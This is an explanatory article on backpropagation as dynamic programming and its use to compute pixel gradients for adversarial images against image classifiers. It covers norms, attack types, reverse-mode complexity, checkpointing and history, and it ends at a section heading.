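# Backpropagation to the pixels: dynamic programming, input gradients and adversarial images

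## Background: images as numbers, networks as functions, and gradients

Backpropagation is an algorithm that computes the derivative of a single number, the result of a calculation, with respect to every quantity that entered the calculation. It is best known for training neural networks, where the result is an error and the derivatives are taken with respect to the network's adjustable weights. The pixels of the input image enter the same calculation, so the algorithm can also compute the derivative of the error, or of any other output, with respect to each pixel. These derivatives form the pixel gradient, which gives the rate at which the output rises or falls as each pixel becomes slightly brighter. The pixel gradient can be used to find a change to the image that a person would hardly notice but that alters the network's output. An image deliberately changed in this way is called an adversarial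 image.

### Images as vectors

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three intensities, for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for image classifiers, therefore holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. Teaching examples are often smaller. The online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning uses grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels with one intensity per pixel, or 784 numbers. "Pixel value" below means one entry of the vector, so a colour pixel has three pixel values.

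Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Networks work with fractions instead, so the deep-learning library PyTorch has a function, *ToTensor* (now deprecated in favour of an equivalent), that rescales the 8-bit values to the range from 0 to 1. On that scale, one 8-bit step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Saving the picture in 8 bits again erases any change smaller than half a step.

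Every possible 224 by 224 colour picture can be thought of as a point in a box with 150,528 dimensions, where each side runs from 0 to 1. A slightly altered picture is a nearby point.

### Layers, logits and the loss

An image classifier is a function from such a vector to one of a fixed list of classes. It consists of layers, and a basic layer has two steps, which the University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, a set of course notes, writes as

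a = Wh + b, then h′ = g(a).

Here h is the vector of values from the layer below (for the first layer, the image), W is a table of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and g is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. The vector h′ is the input to the next layer. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, also computes weighted sums, but each sum covers only a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply to every patch.

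The slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, work through the weighted sum for an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for the class "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog score is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0.0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

The same arithmetic with other weights gives −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide prints 61.95, which omits the bias of −1.2). "Dog" has the highest score, so it is the classifier's answer.

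Without the function g between them, any number of layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The most popular choice of g, according to the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

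The last layer usually has no ReLU and produces one score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size and either sign, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax keeps the classes in the same order and never gives a probability of exactly zero.

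Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is, and this number is the loss. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to a chosen label. In the example the loss is 0.41 if the chosen label is the first class and 2.41 if it is the third. A loss near zero means that the network gives the label almost all of the probability, and the loss grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, a textbook, write the same quantity directly in terms of the logits, as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials minus the logit of the label. (Their names for softmax and cross-entropy are "softargmax" and "logistic loss".)

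Training computes the loss with the correct label, but the formula works for any class. Someone who wants the network to classify a picture of a bus as "ostrich" can compute the loss with "ostrich" as the label.

### Derivatives, gradients and the chain rule

The derivative of a function at a point is the rate at which its output changes as its input changes. It is the change in output divided by the change in input, in the limit as the latter shrinks to zero. For f(x) = x², the derivative at x = 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. Moving x from 3 to 3.01 gives a ratio of (9.0601 − 9) / 0.01 = 6.01, which is close to 6.

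A function of several inputs has one such rate for each input, found by changing that input and holding the others fixed. These rates are the partial derivatives. The Edinburgh notes use f(x, y) = x²y, for which ∂f/∂x = 2xy and ∂f/∂y = x². At x = 3 and y = 2, the function equals 18 and the partial derivatives are 12 and 9.

The gradient is the vector of all the partial derivatives, here (12, 9). We can use it to predict the effect of a small change in all the inputs at once by multiplying each change by the matching entry and adding up the products. If x rises by 0.01 and y falls by 0.02, the prediction is 12 × 0.01 − 9 × 0.02 = −0.06, and the true change is −0.061. The prediction is slightly off because it treats a curved function as a straight one, and the error grows with the size of the step. For a function of an image, the gradient has 150,528 entries, but the prediction works the same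 way.

The chain rule covers calculations that run in stages. If a quantity affects the output only through an intermediate value, the rates along the way multiply; if it acts through several intermediate values, the contributions of the separate routes add up. Suppose that x and y above both depend on a third quantity u, with x = 3u and y = 2u, and that u = 1. Then

df/du = 12 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 54.

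Substitution gives the same answer, because f becomes 18u³, whose derivative at u = 1 is 54. Substitution is just as easy as the chain rule for a function this small, but the full formula for a network with many layers would be unwieldy. The chain rule needs only the derivative of each simple step, and a program can apply it mechanically.

ReLU and the cross-entropy loss both have simple derivatives. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. It has no derivative at exactly zero, where its graph has a kink. Blondel and Roulet describe generalised gradients for such points, built from the slopes at nearby points, and for ReLU these can take any value from 0 to 1. Software usually uses 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of softmax probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the label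 is the first class, the gradient is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), so raising the first logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it.

### One loss, two sets of inputs

A loss depends on both the weights, which are the same for every picture, and the picture itself, so it can have a gradient with respect to either. In the four-pixel classifier, the first term of the dog score is 1.5 × 56, a weight times a pixel value. The score's derivatives with respect to these two numbers are equally easy to obtain. The derivative with respect to the pixel value is the weight, 1.5, and the derivative with respect to the weight is the pixel value, 56.

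Training holds the images and labels fixed and moves the weights so that the loss goes down. To make an adversarial image, one holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels. Mądry and colleagues set out the two problems side by side. With θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation (the change added to the image, one number per pixel value), they are

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y);
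- crafting an adversarial image: choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), with δ small.

Training minimises the average of this loss over a whole collection of images, so each adjustment of the weights is a compromise between them, while the perturbation is chosen for only one image. Training also adjusts many more numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights, trained on 1.3 million pictures in 1000 classes. That is about 400 times as many weights as there are values in a 224 by 224 colour image. The image's 150,528 values can still be adjusted separately, which leaves a great deal of freedom, and a single backward pass computes the derivative for every one of them with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

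### The size of a change

The condition "with δ small" needs a measure of size, and such a measure is called a norm. Take a four-pixel grey image and the perturbation δ = (0.01, −0.02, 0, 0.02). Three norms are in common use:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel value, here 0.02.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0 + 0.0004) = 0.03.
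- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.01 + 0.02 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.05.

The three norms are similar for four pixels, but they can differ greatly for a real image. A change of 0.01 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an L-infinity norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of about 3.9 and an L1 norm of about 1,505. A change of 0.5 to a single value has a norm of 0.5 under all three. The first perturbation is much smaller than the second under L-infinity but much larger under L2 and L1, so a claim that one perturbation is smaller than another means little unless it specifies the norm.

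The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to the image allowed, as measured by the chosen norm. With an L-infinity budget of 0.01, each pixel value may change by at most 0.01, independently of the others. With an L2 budget, the pixels share the budget, so a large change to one leaves less for the others. Under any norm, the altered values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

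Norms only roughly measure how noticeable a change is to a human viewer. Mądry and colleagues point out that small rotations and shifts of a picture fall outside these definitions. Shifting a photograph sideways by a pixel or two barely changes its appearance, but the pixel values can change a lot at edges and in fine textures, so the norm of the difference can be large. Researchers still use norms because they are easy to compute with and because a tiny L-infinity change, at least, is hard to see.

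### Adversarial images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that they had deliberately and imperceptibly perturbed to change a network's prediction. In machine learning, an "example" is a single input. They had expected a network that does well on new photographs to be stable under tiny changes to them, since a tiny change does not turn one kind of object into another. But for every network they studied, including AlexNet, they found misclassified images very close to the originals.

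Later authors sometimes use the term "adversarial example" more broadly. Mądry and colleagues use it for any input that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave, including an imperceptibly altered photograph. Here it has the narrower meaning of an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gives a wrong output or one that they chose.

That definition covers two different aims. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any answer other than the correct one, and the natural method is to increase the loss for the correct label, as in the maximisation above. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular answer. Course slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe this as finding a very similar image for which a specific other class has the highest score. The attacker replaces the correct label in the loss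 with the target label and changes the pixels to reduce that loss. Szegedy and colleagues posed their original problem in this targeted form. The targeted aim is more demanding, since any image that meets it (with a wrong class as the target) also meets the untargeted one.

An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights and can run the backward pass on any image to get the exact pixel gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or only the predicted class. The attacker then has to estimate the gradient from many queries, use the gradient of another model, or work without one.

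## Backpropagation as dynamic programming

An attacker in the white-box setting can compute the exact pixel gradient with a backward pass. Computing this gradient by applying the chain rule to one route through a deep network at a time would take longer than a human lifetime. Backpropagation takes a fraction of a second because it is a form of dynamic programming, which solves each overlapping part of a calculation once, stores the answer, and reuses it.

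### The chain rule as a sum over paths

Any calculation made of simple steps corresponds to a computational graph. Each value is a node, and an edge runs from node j to node i if the step that computes i uses j directly. The edges cannot form a loop, since a step can use only values that already exist. The number on the edge from j to i is the partial derivative of i with respect to j.

On such a graph, by the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is

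the sum, over all paths from the input to the output, of the product of the edge derivatives on the path.

In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) calls this expression Bauer's formula, after a 1974 paper by Friedrich Bauer on computational graphs and rounding errors.

The formula is correct but impractical for a deep network. Take a network with one output and 10 hidden layers of 100 nodes each, in which every node feeds every node of the next layer. A path from one input passes through one of 100 nodes in each layer, so there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ paths. A computer that handled a billion paths per second would need about 3,000 years to find the derivative with respect to that single input. But the hidden layers are connected by only 9 × 100 × 100 = 90,000 edges. The paths combine these same edges in different ways, so almost all of the multiplication is repeated.

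Factoring removes the repetition. *Calculus on Computational Graphs* (2015), a blog post by Christopher Olah, illustrates this with three nodes, X, Y and Z. Three edges lead from X to Y, with derivatives α, β and γ, and three lead from Y to Z, with derivatives δ, ε and ζ. The sum over paths has nine products, from αδ to γζ, but it equals

(α + β + γ)(δ + ε + ζ),

which needs one multiplication. With ten such stages in a row there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, and the factored form would still use each of the 30 edges once.

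### The recursion and its table

The adjoint of a node is the derivative of the final output with respect to that node's value. Adding a tiny amount to the value just after the program computes it changes the output by that amount times the adjoint.

Every path from node j to the output starts with one edge, to some node i that uses j, and then continues along a path from i to the output. We can therefore sort the paths by their first edge. All the paths in one group share the derivative of that edge, which we can take outside a bracket. Inside the bracket is the sum over all paths from i to the output, and that is the adjoint of i. This gives the recursion

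adjoint(j) = sum, over all nodes i that use j, of (derivative of i with respect to j) × adjoint(i).

In the vocabulary of dynamic programming, the subproblem is to find the adjoint of one node, and the table has one entry per node. The base case is the output, whose adjoint is 1 because it changes one for one with itself. The program fills the table from the output back towards the inputs, so that it reaches a node only after it has finished all the nodes that use it. In pseudocode:

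```
# forward pass
for each node i, from the inputs to the output:
    value[i] = result of step i, from the values it uses

# backward pass
for each node i:
    adjoint[i] = 0
adjoint[output] = 1
for each node i, from the output to the inputs:
    for each node j that step i uses:
        adjoint[j] = adjoint[j] + adjoint[i] * (derivative of i with respect to j)
```

The inner loop in the pseudocode runs over the nodes that i uses, whereas the recursion runs over the nodes that use j. Both give the same sums. Griewank explains that programs usually use the pseudocode's version because each step of a calculation lists its inputs but not the later steps that will need its result.

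Each edge requires one multiplication and one addition. The ten-layer network therefore needs about 90,000 multiplications instead of 10²⁰ products, and the same computer would finish in under a millisecond.

Olah's main example is e = (a + b)(b + 1) at a = 2 and b = 1. The intermediate values are c = a + b = 3 and d = b + 1 = 2, so the output is e = cd = 6. Each edge into an addition has a derivative of 1. The derivative of e with respect to c is d, or 2, and with respect to d it is c, or 3.

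By the path formula, a reaches e only through c, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. The input b has one path through c and another through d, which give 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. The table gives the same answers, filled from the top row down:

| Node | Value | Nodes that use it | Adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 6 | none (output) | 1 |
| d | 2 | e | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| c | 3 | e | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| b | 1 | c and d | 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5 |
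| a | 2 | c | 1 × 2 = 2 |

As a check, raising b from 1 to 1.01 gives e = 3.01 × 2.01 = 6.0501, a rise of about 5 × 0.01.

This graph is too small for the table to save much. Griewank takes a slightly larger one from the work of the Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa. It has inputs u₀ and u₁. A node u₂ uses both inputs, u₃ uses u₁ and u₂, and the output u₄ uses u₂ and u₃. Two paths lead from u₀ to the output and three from u₁. Computing the two derivatives path by path takes seven multiplications. Using the table takes four, because the program computes the adjoint of u₂ once and uses it for both inputs.

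### Forward mode and reverse mode

The sum over paths can also be factored from the input end, which is called forward mode. In one sweep, forward mode computes the derivative of every node with respect to one chosen input. It starts with 1 at that input and 0 at all the others, and moves in the same direction as the calculation itself. Forward mode is also dynamic programming, because it stores and reuses shared results, but its table differs from that of backpropagation, or reverse mode, which holds the derivative of one output with respect to every node.

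Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, a survey, work through both modes for

y = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, where y is about 11.652. A forward sweep for x₁ gives 0.5 for the logarithm, 5 for the product and 0 for the sine, so the derivative of y is 5.5. The derivative with respect to x₂ needs a second forward sweep. A single reverse sweep starts with 1 at y and passes back 1 to the logarithm, 1 to the product and −1 to the sine. The adjoint of x₁ is then 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 5 = 5.5, and that of x₂ is 1 × 2 − 1 × cos 5 = 1.716.

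The difference is trivial for two inputs, but for a function with a million inputs and one output, forward mode needs a million sweeps and reverse mode needs one. Forward mode has the advantage when a function has one input and many outputs. A loss is a single value that depends on a very large number of weights and pixels, so reverse mode suits it.

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, with one row per output and one column per input. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a layered network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. The modes differ in where they put the brackets in this product, which changes the amount of computation but not the result.

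Suppose a network has 784 inputs, two layers of 100 values and a single output. The derivative of the output is the product of a 1 by 100 matrix, a 100 by 100 matrix and a 100 by 784 matrix. If we multiply from the output end, the first product takes 1 × 100 × 100 = 10,000 multiplications and gives a single row. The second takes 1 × 100 × 784 = 78,400, for a total of 88,400. If we multiply from the input end, the first product takes 100 × 100 × 784 = 7,840,000 multiplications and gives a 100 by 784 matrix. The second takes another 78,400, for a total of 7,918,400. Reverse mode, which starts at the output, does about a ninetieth of the work because each intermediate result is a single row.

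Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2023), in *BACKpropagation through BACK substitution with a BACKslash*, express the same idea as linear equations. The recursion gives one equation per node, with the adjoints as the unknowns. If the nodes are listed in the order they are calculated, each equation contains only its own adjoint and those of later nodes. Such a system is triangular, and the standard way to solve it is back substitution, which means solving the last equation, putting the answer into the one before, and continuing to the first. These are exactly the steps of backpropagation on a computational graph. Solving n equations without this structure would usually take a number of operations proportional to n³.

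Edelman and colleagues also count multiplications for a chain of n layers with one weight entering at each layer. Forward mode needs n(n − 1)/2 multiplications and reverse mode needs 2n − 3, so for 100 layers forward mode needs 4,950 and reverse mode 197. The derivative for an early weight contains all the factors of the derivative for a later one, so reverse mode keeps a running product and extends it by one factor at each layer.

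### The cheap gradient result

The backward pass provably takes at most a fixed multiple of the forward pass's computation, regardless of the number of inputs, because each forward step adds only a small, fixed amount of work to the backward pass. For a multiplication v = pq, the edge derivatives are q and p, so the backward pass adds adjoint(v) × q to the adjoint of p and adjoint(v) × p to the adjoint of q. This takes two multiplications in addition to the original one. An addition has edge derivatives of 1, so it needs no multiplications. Computing the function and its entire gradient therefore takes at most three times as many multiplications as computing the function alone.

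Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved this bound of 3 for functions built from the four arithmetic operations. Their measure, nonscalar complexity, counts multiplications and divisions but not multiplications by constants or additions.

A standard illustration is Speelpenning's example, the product of n variables x₁x₂…xₙ. The derivative with respect to each variable is the product of all the others. For 100 variables, computing the derivatives separately takes 100 × 98 = 9,800 multiplications. Evaluating the function takes 99, and backpropagation computes both the function and its gradient in at most three times that many, or 297.

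Other authors count operations differently and get different constants. *Lower Bounds for Tropical Circuits and Dynamic Programs* (2014) states the Baur–Strassen bound with a factor of 4 for polynomials, counting every addition and multiplication. Course notes by Sham Kakade give a factor of 5. Baydin and colleagues quote a constant that is always below 6 and typically 2 or 3 for general programs, which may also contain steps such as logarithms and sines. In their formulas, computing the derivatives of m outputs with respect to n inputs takes n times this constant in forward mode and m times this constant in reverse mode, measured in evaluations of the function.

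Griewank calls the result the "cheap gradient principle" and quotes a 1982 remark by the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who said that a careful program usually needs 1.5 times as much computation for a function and its gradient as for the function alone. Wolfe was correcting a common assumption that the ratio is about n + 1 for a function of n variables. That ratio is right for finite differences, where one nudges each input in turn and runs the function again. Finite differences are also inexact. A large nudge introduces error from the function's curvature, and a very small one means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error.

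These constants all refer to operation counts. The ratio of running times can be much larger, as Griewank warns, and one cause is memory.

### Memory and checkpointing

The backward pass uses values from the forward pass. In Baydin and colleagues' example, the derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to x₂ is the value of x₁, and the derivative of sin x₂ is cos x₂. For a ReLU, the program needs to store whether the input was positive. The backward pass uses these values in reverse order, so the simplest solution is to keep every intermediate value until the backward pass has used it. Storage then grows with the number of operations, whereas the calculation alone could discard most values almost immediately. Forward mode doesn't need this extra storage because it computes each derivative alongside the value.

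Checkpointing reduces the storage by repeating some of the calculation. Suppose a network has 100 layers and the program keeps only the input to every tenth layer. When the backward pass reaches the last ten layers, the program runs them forward again from their checkpoint and keeps the results until it has used them. It then does the same for the ten layers before. The program holds at most about 20 layers' worth of values at a time instead of 100, but does roughly one additional forward pass of computation.

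Checkpoints can also be nested. The program stores the state at the halfway point, then applies the same method to the second half and afterwards to the first. For 1,024 steps, this needs 11 stored states instead of 1,024, and the repeated work amounts to about five forward passes. Griewank describes the general trade-off, in which both memory and running time can grow by a factor that is only logarithmic in the length of the calculation. In 2000, Griewank and Walther published *revolve*, a routine that generates checkpointing schedules, and proved that its schedules are optimal.

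### Why a full Jacobian is harder

The cheap gradient result applies to functions with one output. With m outputs, reverse mode needs m sweeps, and in general no method avoids this kind of extra work. Griewank shows this with the function F(x) = b sin(aᵀx), which takes the sine of a weighted sum of n inputs and multiplies it by each of m constants. Evaluating F takes about n + m multiplications, but its Jacobian has n × m entries, usually all different, and any method has to produce them all. For n = m = 1,000, evaluating F takes about 2,000 multiplications, while the Jacobian has a million entries.

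Finding how to compute a full Jacobian with the fewest operations is also a hard problem. For example, if a network has layer widths 100, 100, 1, 100 and 100, from input to output, its Jacobian is a product of four matrices. Multiplying them in order from either end takes 1,020,000 multiplications. Multiplying the two matrices on each side of the narrow layer first, then combining the results, takes only 30,000. For a simple chain of dense matrices like this one, though, a program can find the best bracketing efficiently. *Matrix-Free Jacobian Chaining* (2024) gives a dynamic programming algorithm for a closely related optimisation problem, with a running time that grows with the cube of the number of factors.

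A general computational graph offers many more possible orders than a simple chain. Naumann (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Chain Rule of Differential Calculus*, attributes the difficulty of finding the best one to data dependences among the elementary steps. In an earlier paper, which Griewank cites, Naumann proved that computing a Jacobian with the fewest operations is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph, and one that did would also solve a large family of other problems long believed to be intractable.

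In vertex elimination, a common family of methods, a program removes intermediate nodes one at a time and connects each removed node's predecessors directly to its successors, labelling the new edges with the products of the old edge derivatives. Bentert, Crane and colleagues (2025) prove in *Structural Optimal Jacobian Accumulation and Minimum Edge Count are NP-Complete* that finding the removal order with the fewest multiplications is NP-complete, even if all the edge derivatives are independent of one another. The difficulty for these methods therefore doesn't depend on coincidences, such as two edges that carry the same derivative and so allow a shortcut. Their exact algorithm takes time that roughly doubles with each additional node, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory no algorithm can do substantially better.

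An attacker who wants the gradient of a single loss can ignore the choice of computation order. One reverse sweep already takes no more computation than a few evaluations of the function, so a better order would save little.

### Does the name "dynamic programming" fit?

Richard Bellman, an American mathematician, developed dynamic programming in the 1950s for problems in which someone has to make a series of decisions. In his method, the value of a situation is the best that any available decision can achieve, counting both its immediate cost and the value of the situation to which it leads. A small example is the shortest route through a network of one-way roads:

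- shortest route: distance(j) = minimum, over the next nodes i, of length(j to i) + distance(i);
- backpropagation: adjoint(j) = sum, over the next nodes i, of derivative(j to i) × adjoint(i).

Both recursions fill a table with one entry per node, working backwards from the destination. Both are valid because one operation distributes over another. Backpropagation uses the fact that multiplication distributes over addition, so ab + ac = a(b + c), and the shortest-path recursion uses the fact that addition distributes over the minimum, so min(a + b, a + c) = a + min(b, c). A program can therefore compute the result from a node to the destination before it considers how to reach that node. If we read the edge derivatives in Olah's graph as road lengths, the shortest route from b to e has length min(1 + 2, 1 + 3) = 3. Backpropagation combines the same four numbers into the derivative 1 × 2 +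 1 × 3 = 5.

Backpropagation is dynamic programming in the wider sense that computer scientists have long used, which covers any method that tabulates overlapping subproblems. A common classroom example is counting the routes across a grid, which involves no optimisation. Backpropagation falls outside Bellman's original sense of the term, because it does not choose between paths and its recursion for adjoints therefore has no minimum. Olah and *Mates of Costate*, a blog post on backpropagation and control theory, both use the label without reservation. Saghir (2017), in *The many incarnations of computational graphs, linearization, and dynamic programming*, groups backpropagation with belief propagation, which computes probabilities in networks of related variables, and the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations. He describes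 all three as summing over paths. This is loose for Viterbi, which takes a maximum, but Viterbi reuses work in the same way as the other two.

Optimal control, the theory of how to steer a system over time, connects backpropagation more closely to Bellman. The cost-to-go is the total cost from a given moment until the end, as a function of the system's state at that moment. Bellman's equation expresses the cost-to-go at one step as the minimum, over the possible controls, of the cost of that step plus the cost-to-go at the next. If the controls are fixed, the equation becomes a recursion without the minimum. Differentiating this recursion with respect to the state gives the recursion for the adjoints, so each adjoint is the derivative of the cost-to-go with respect to the state.

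*Mates of Costate* has the equations for a standard case. A state x evolves as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where u is the control, and each step adds a cost of ½(xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ). The adjoints p, which control theorists call costates, obey

pₜ₋₁ = Aᵀpₜ + Qxₜ.

The first term carries the effect on all later costs back through one step of the system, and the second adds the effect on the cost at time t. In a network, the layers correspond to the time steps. Usually only the last layer has a cost, so the second term is zero at the earlier layers.

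Bellman's method, however, requires the cost-to-go for every state the system could be in. For a state made of 100 numbers with ten possible levels each, that would be a table of 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The backward pass requires only the slope of the cost-to-go at the one state the forward pass reached, which is 100 numbers. This makes the computation feasible, but it also means the result is valid only close to that state.

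### "Just the chain rule"

The derivation of the recursion uses only the chain rule and the distributive law, but the chain rule determines only what the derivative equals, not how to compute it. The sum over 10²⁰ paths and the table with 90,000 multiplications both apply the rule correctly, and the choice between them is a matter of algorithms. People often dismiss backpropagation as just the chain rule, and Olah writes that this was his own first reaction. *Mates of Costate* objects that an efficient evaluation has to be careful about reusing information. Backpropagation also applies to programs, which name intermediate results and use them several times, while the chain rule of a calculus course applies to formulas. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe designing software for this as often "more about compilers than about calculus".

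A related dispute concerns symbolic differentiation, in which a program turns the formula for a function into a formula for its derivative. Baydin and colleagues insist that backpropagation is distinct from this. They write that careless symbolic differentiation can produce expressions that grow exponentially, a problem called expression swell. Their example is a function that applies the step 4v(1 − v) three times. The function fits on one short line, but its unsimplified derivative has four long terms that repeat most of the same factors.

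Laue (2019), in *On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation*, replies that the two methods perform the same operations. He attributes the swell to how a program stores expressions. His example squares a number three times: t₁ = x·x, t₂ = t₁·t₁, f = t₂·t₂. The graph has three steps, but a single formula without intermediate names contains x eight times. With 30 squarings, the formula would contain over a billion copies of x even before differentiation. If the symbolic program keeps a pointer to each shared subexpression instead of copying it, and stores each derivative for reuse, the swell does not occur.

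Laue's explanation of what causes the swell is convincing. But his two conditions, sharing and storing, define dynamic programming, so the equivalence holds for symbolic differentiation with dynamic programming added. The result is also not necessarily *reverse* mode. A program that stores the derivative of each subexpression with respect to a given input builds the forward-mode table, and it would need a million such tables for a million inputs. To match backpropagation, it must also apply the differentiation rules starting from the output.

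### History

Griewank credits the reverse mode to a long list of people, who came to it from different fields and mostly without knowing of one another. Control theory was among the earliest of these fields. Baydin and colleagues find the essence of reverse mode, for continuous time, in the maximum principle that the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed around 1960. According to *Mates of Costate*, Stuart Dreyfus credited the method of adjoints to Arthur Bryson, who presented it in a 1961 paper on allocating resources over several stages. Henry Kelley's work on optimal flight paths (1960) and Dreyfus's own paper on variational problems (1962) belong to the same line of research. In chemical engineering, Ostrowski used the reverse mode for models of industrial processes in about 1965.

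By Linnainmaa's own account to Griewank, he thought of the method in 1970, in a park in Copenhagen one sunny afternoon. At the time he was studying how much the rounding error in each intermediate result of a computation affects the final answer. To a first approximation, the effect is the error times the adjoint of the node where it occurs, so he needed all the adjoints at once. He published some of the results in English in 1976, but he did not promote them as an efficient way to compute gradients, and they attracted little attention.

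In 1974 Paul Werbos stated the method more formally for calculations in discrete steps. In 1980 Bert Speelpenning wrote the first software that automatically performed the reverse-mode transformation on a general program. Griewank rediscovered the method in 1987, after a colleague, Jorge Moré, challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about the same amount of computation as the function itself.

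Among neural-network researchers, David Parker reinvented backpropagation in 1985, and David Rumelhart and his colleagues made it famous in 1986. Baydin and colleagues report that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery, and that Werbos's work had gone unappreciated until Parker found it. Olah suggests that backpropagation, which looks simple in hindsight, took so long to discover because few people studied networks of this type and it was not obvious that derivatives were the right way to train them. Training with derivatives became attractive only once people knew that they could be computed efficiently, and before then people had little reason to look for an efficient method.

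## From weight gradients to pixel gradients

One table of adjoints covers both the weights and the pixels. They meet in the first layer, which computes the weighted sums a = Wx + b from the image x. Let d be the vector of adjoints of these sums, one entry per sum. (Textbooks often call it δ, which here stands for a perturbation.)

As in the dog score, the derivative of a term Wᵢⱼxⱼ with respect to the weight is the pixel value, and the other way round. Each weight enters only one sum, but each pixel value can enter all of them, so its adjoint adds up the contributions from every sum. In matrix form,

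- weight gradient = d xᵀ,
- pixel gradient = Wᵀ d.

The gradient for the biases is d itself. The University of Edinburgh notes give the same rules for every layer. Above the first layer, backpropagation needs the product Wᵀd to carry the adjoints to the layer below. At the first layer, this product is the gradient for the pixels, and training normally skips it because the pixels are not adjusted. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, remarks that standard backpropagation does not use this gradient, although one more step down from the first hidden layer would produce it. Zemel makes the same point in the course slides *COMS 4995 Lecture 7* and adds that the gradient could help interpret or break a model.

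Every row of the weight gradient is the image multiplied by a single number. The pixel gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so it need not resemble the image. If a program processes a batch of images together, the weight gradient is the sum of the contributions from all of them, while each image has its own pixel gradient.

### A three-pixel network

For example, suppose a network receives an image with pixel values x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8). Its first layer has two rows of weights, (1, −2, 1) and (2, 1, −1), no biases, and a ReLU after each weighted sum. The score s is the first hidden value minus the second, and the network outputs "class A" if s is positive and "class B" otherwise.

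The forward pass gives

- first sum: 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.9,
- second sum: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and s = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The answer is class A.

The backward pass starts with an adjoint of 1 at s. The first hidden value enters s with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so their adjoints are 1 and −1. Both ReLUs have slope 1 here, which gives d = (1, −1). The pixel gradient is therefore the first row of weights minus the second:

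(1, −2, 1) − (2, 1, −1) = (−1, −3, 2).

| Quantity | Value | Adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| score s | 0.5 | 1 |
| hidden values | (0.9, 0.4) | (1, −1) |
| weighted sums | (0.9, 0.4) | (1, −1) |
| first row of weights | (1, −2, 1) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) |
| second row of weights | (2, 1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.2, −0.8) |
| pixels | (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) | (−1, −3, 2) |

We can check the derivative for the second pixel by finite differences. Raising the pixel from 0.2 to 0.21 changes the sums to 0.88 and 0.41, so s falls from 0.5 to 0.47, and the estimated derivative is −0.03 / 0.01 = −3. This matches the backpropagated value exactly because the network is linear as long as neither sum changes sign. If the second pixel rises past 0.65, the first sum becomes negative, its ReLU outputs zero, and the derivative changes from −3 to −1.

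We can also start from a loss. If the two hidden values are the logits for A and B, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.62. The cross-entropy for label A then has adjoints of −0.38 and 0.38 at the logits, where the score had 1 and −1. The loss's pixel gradient is therefore −0.38 times the score's, or about (0.38, 1.13, −0.76), so any small change that lowers the score raises the loss.

### Backward rules for image layers

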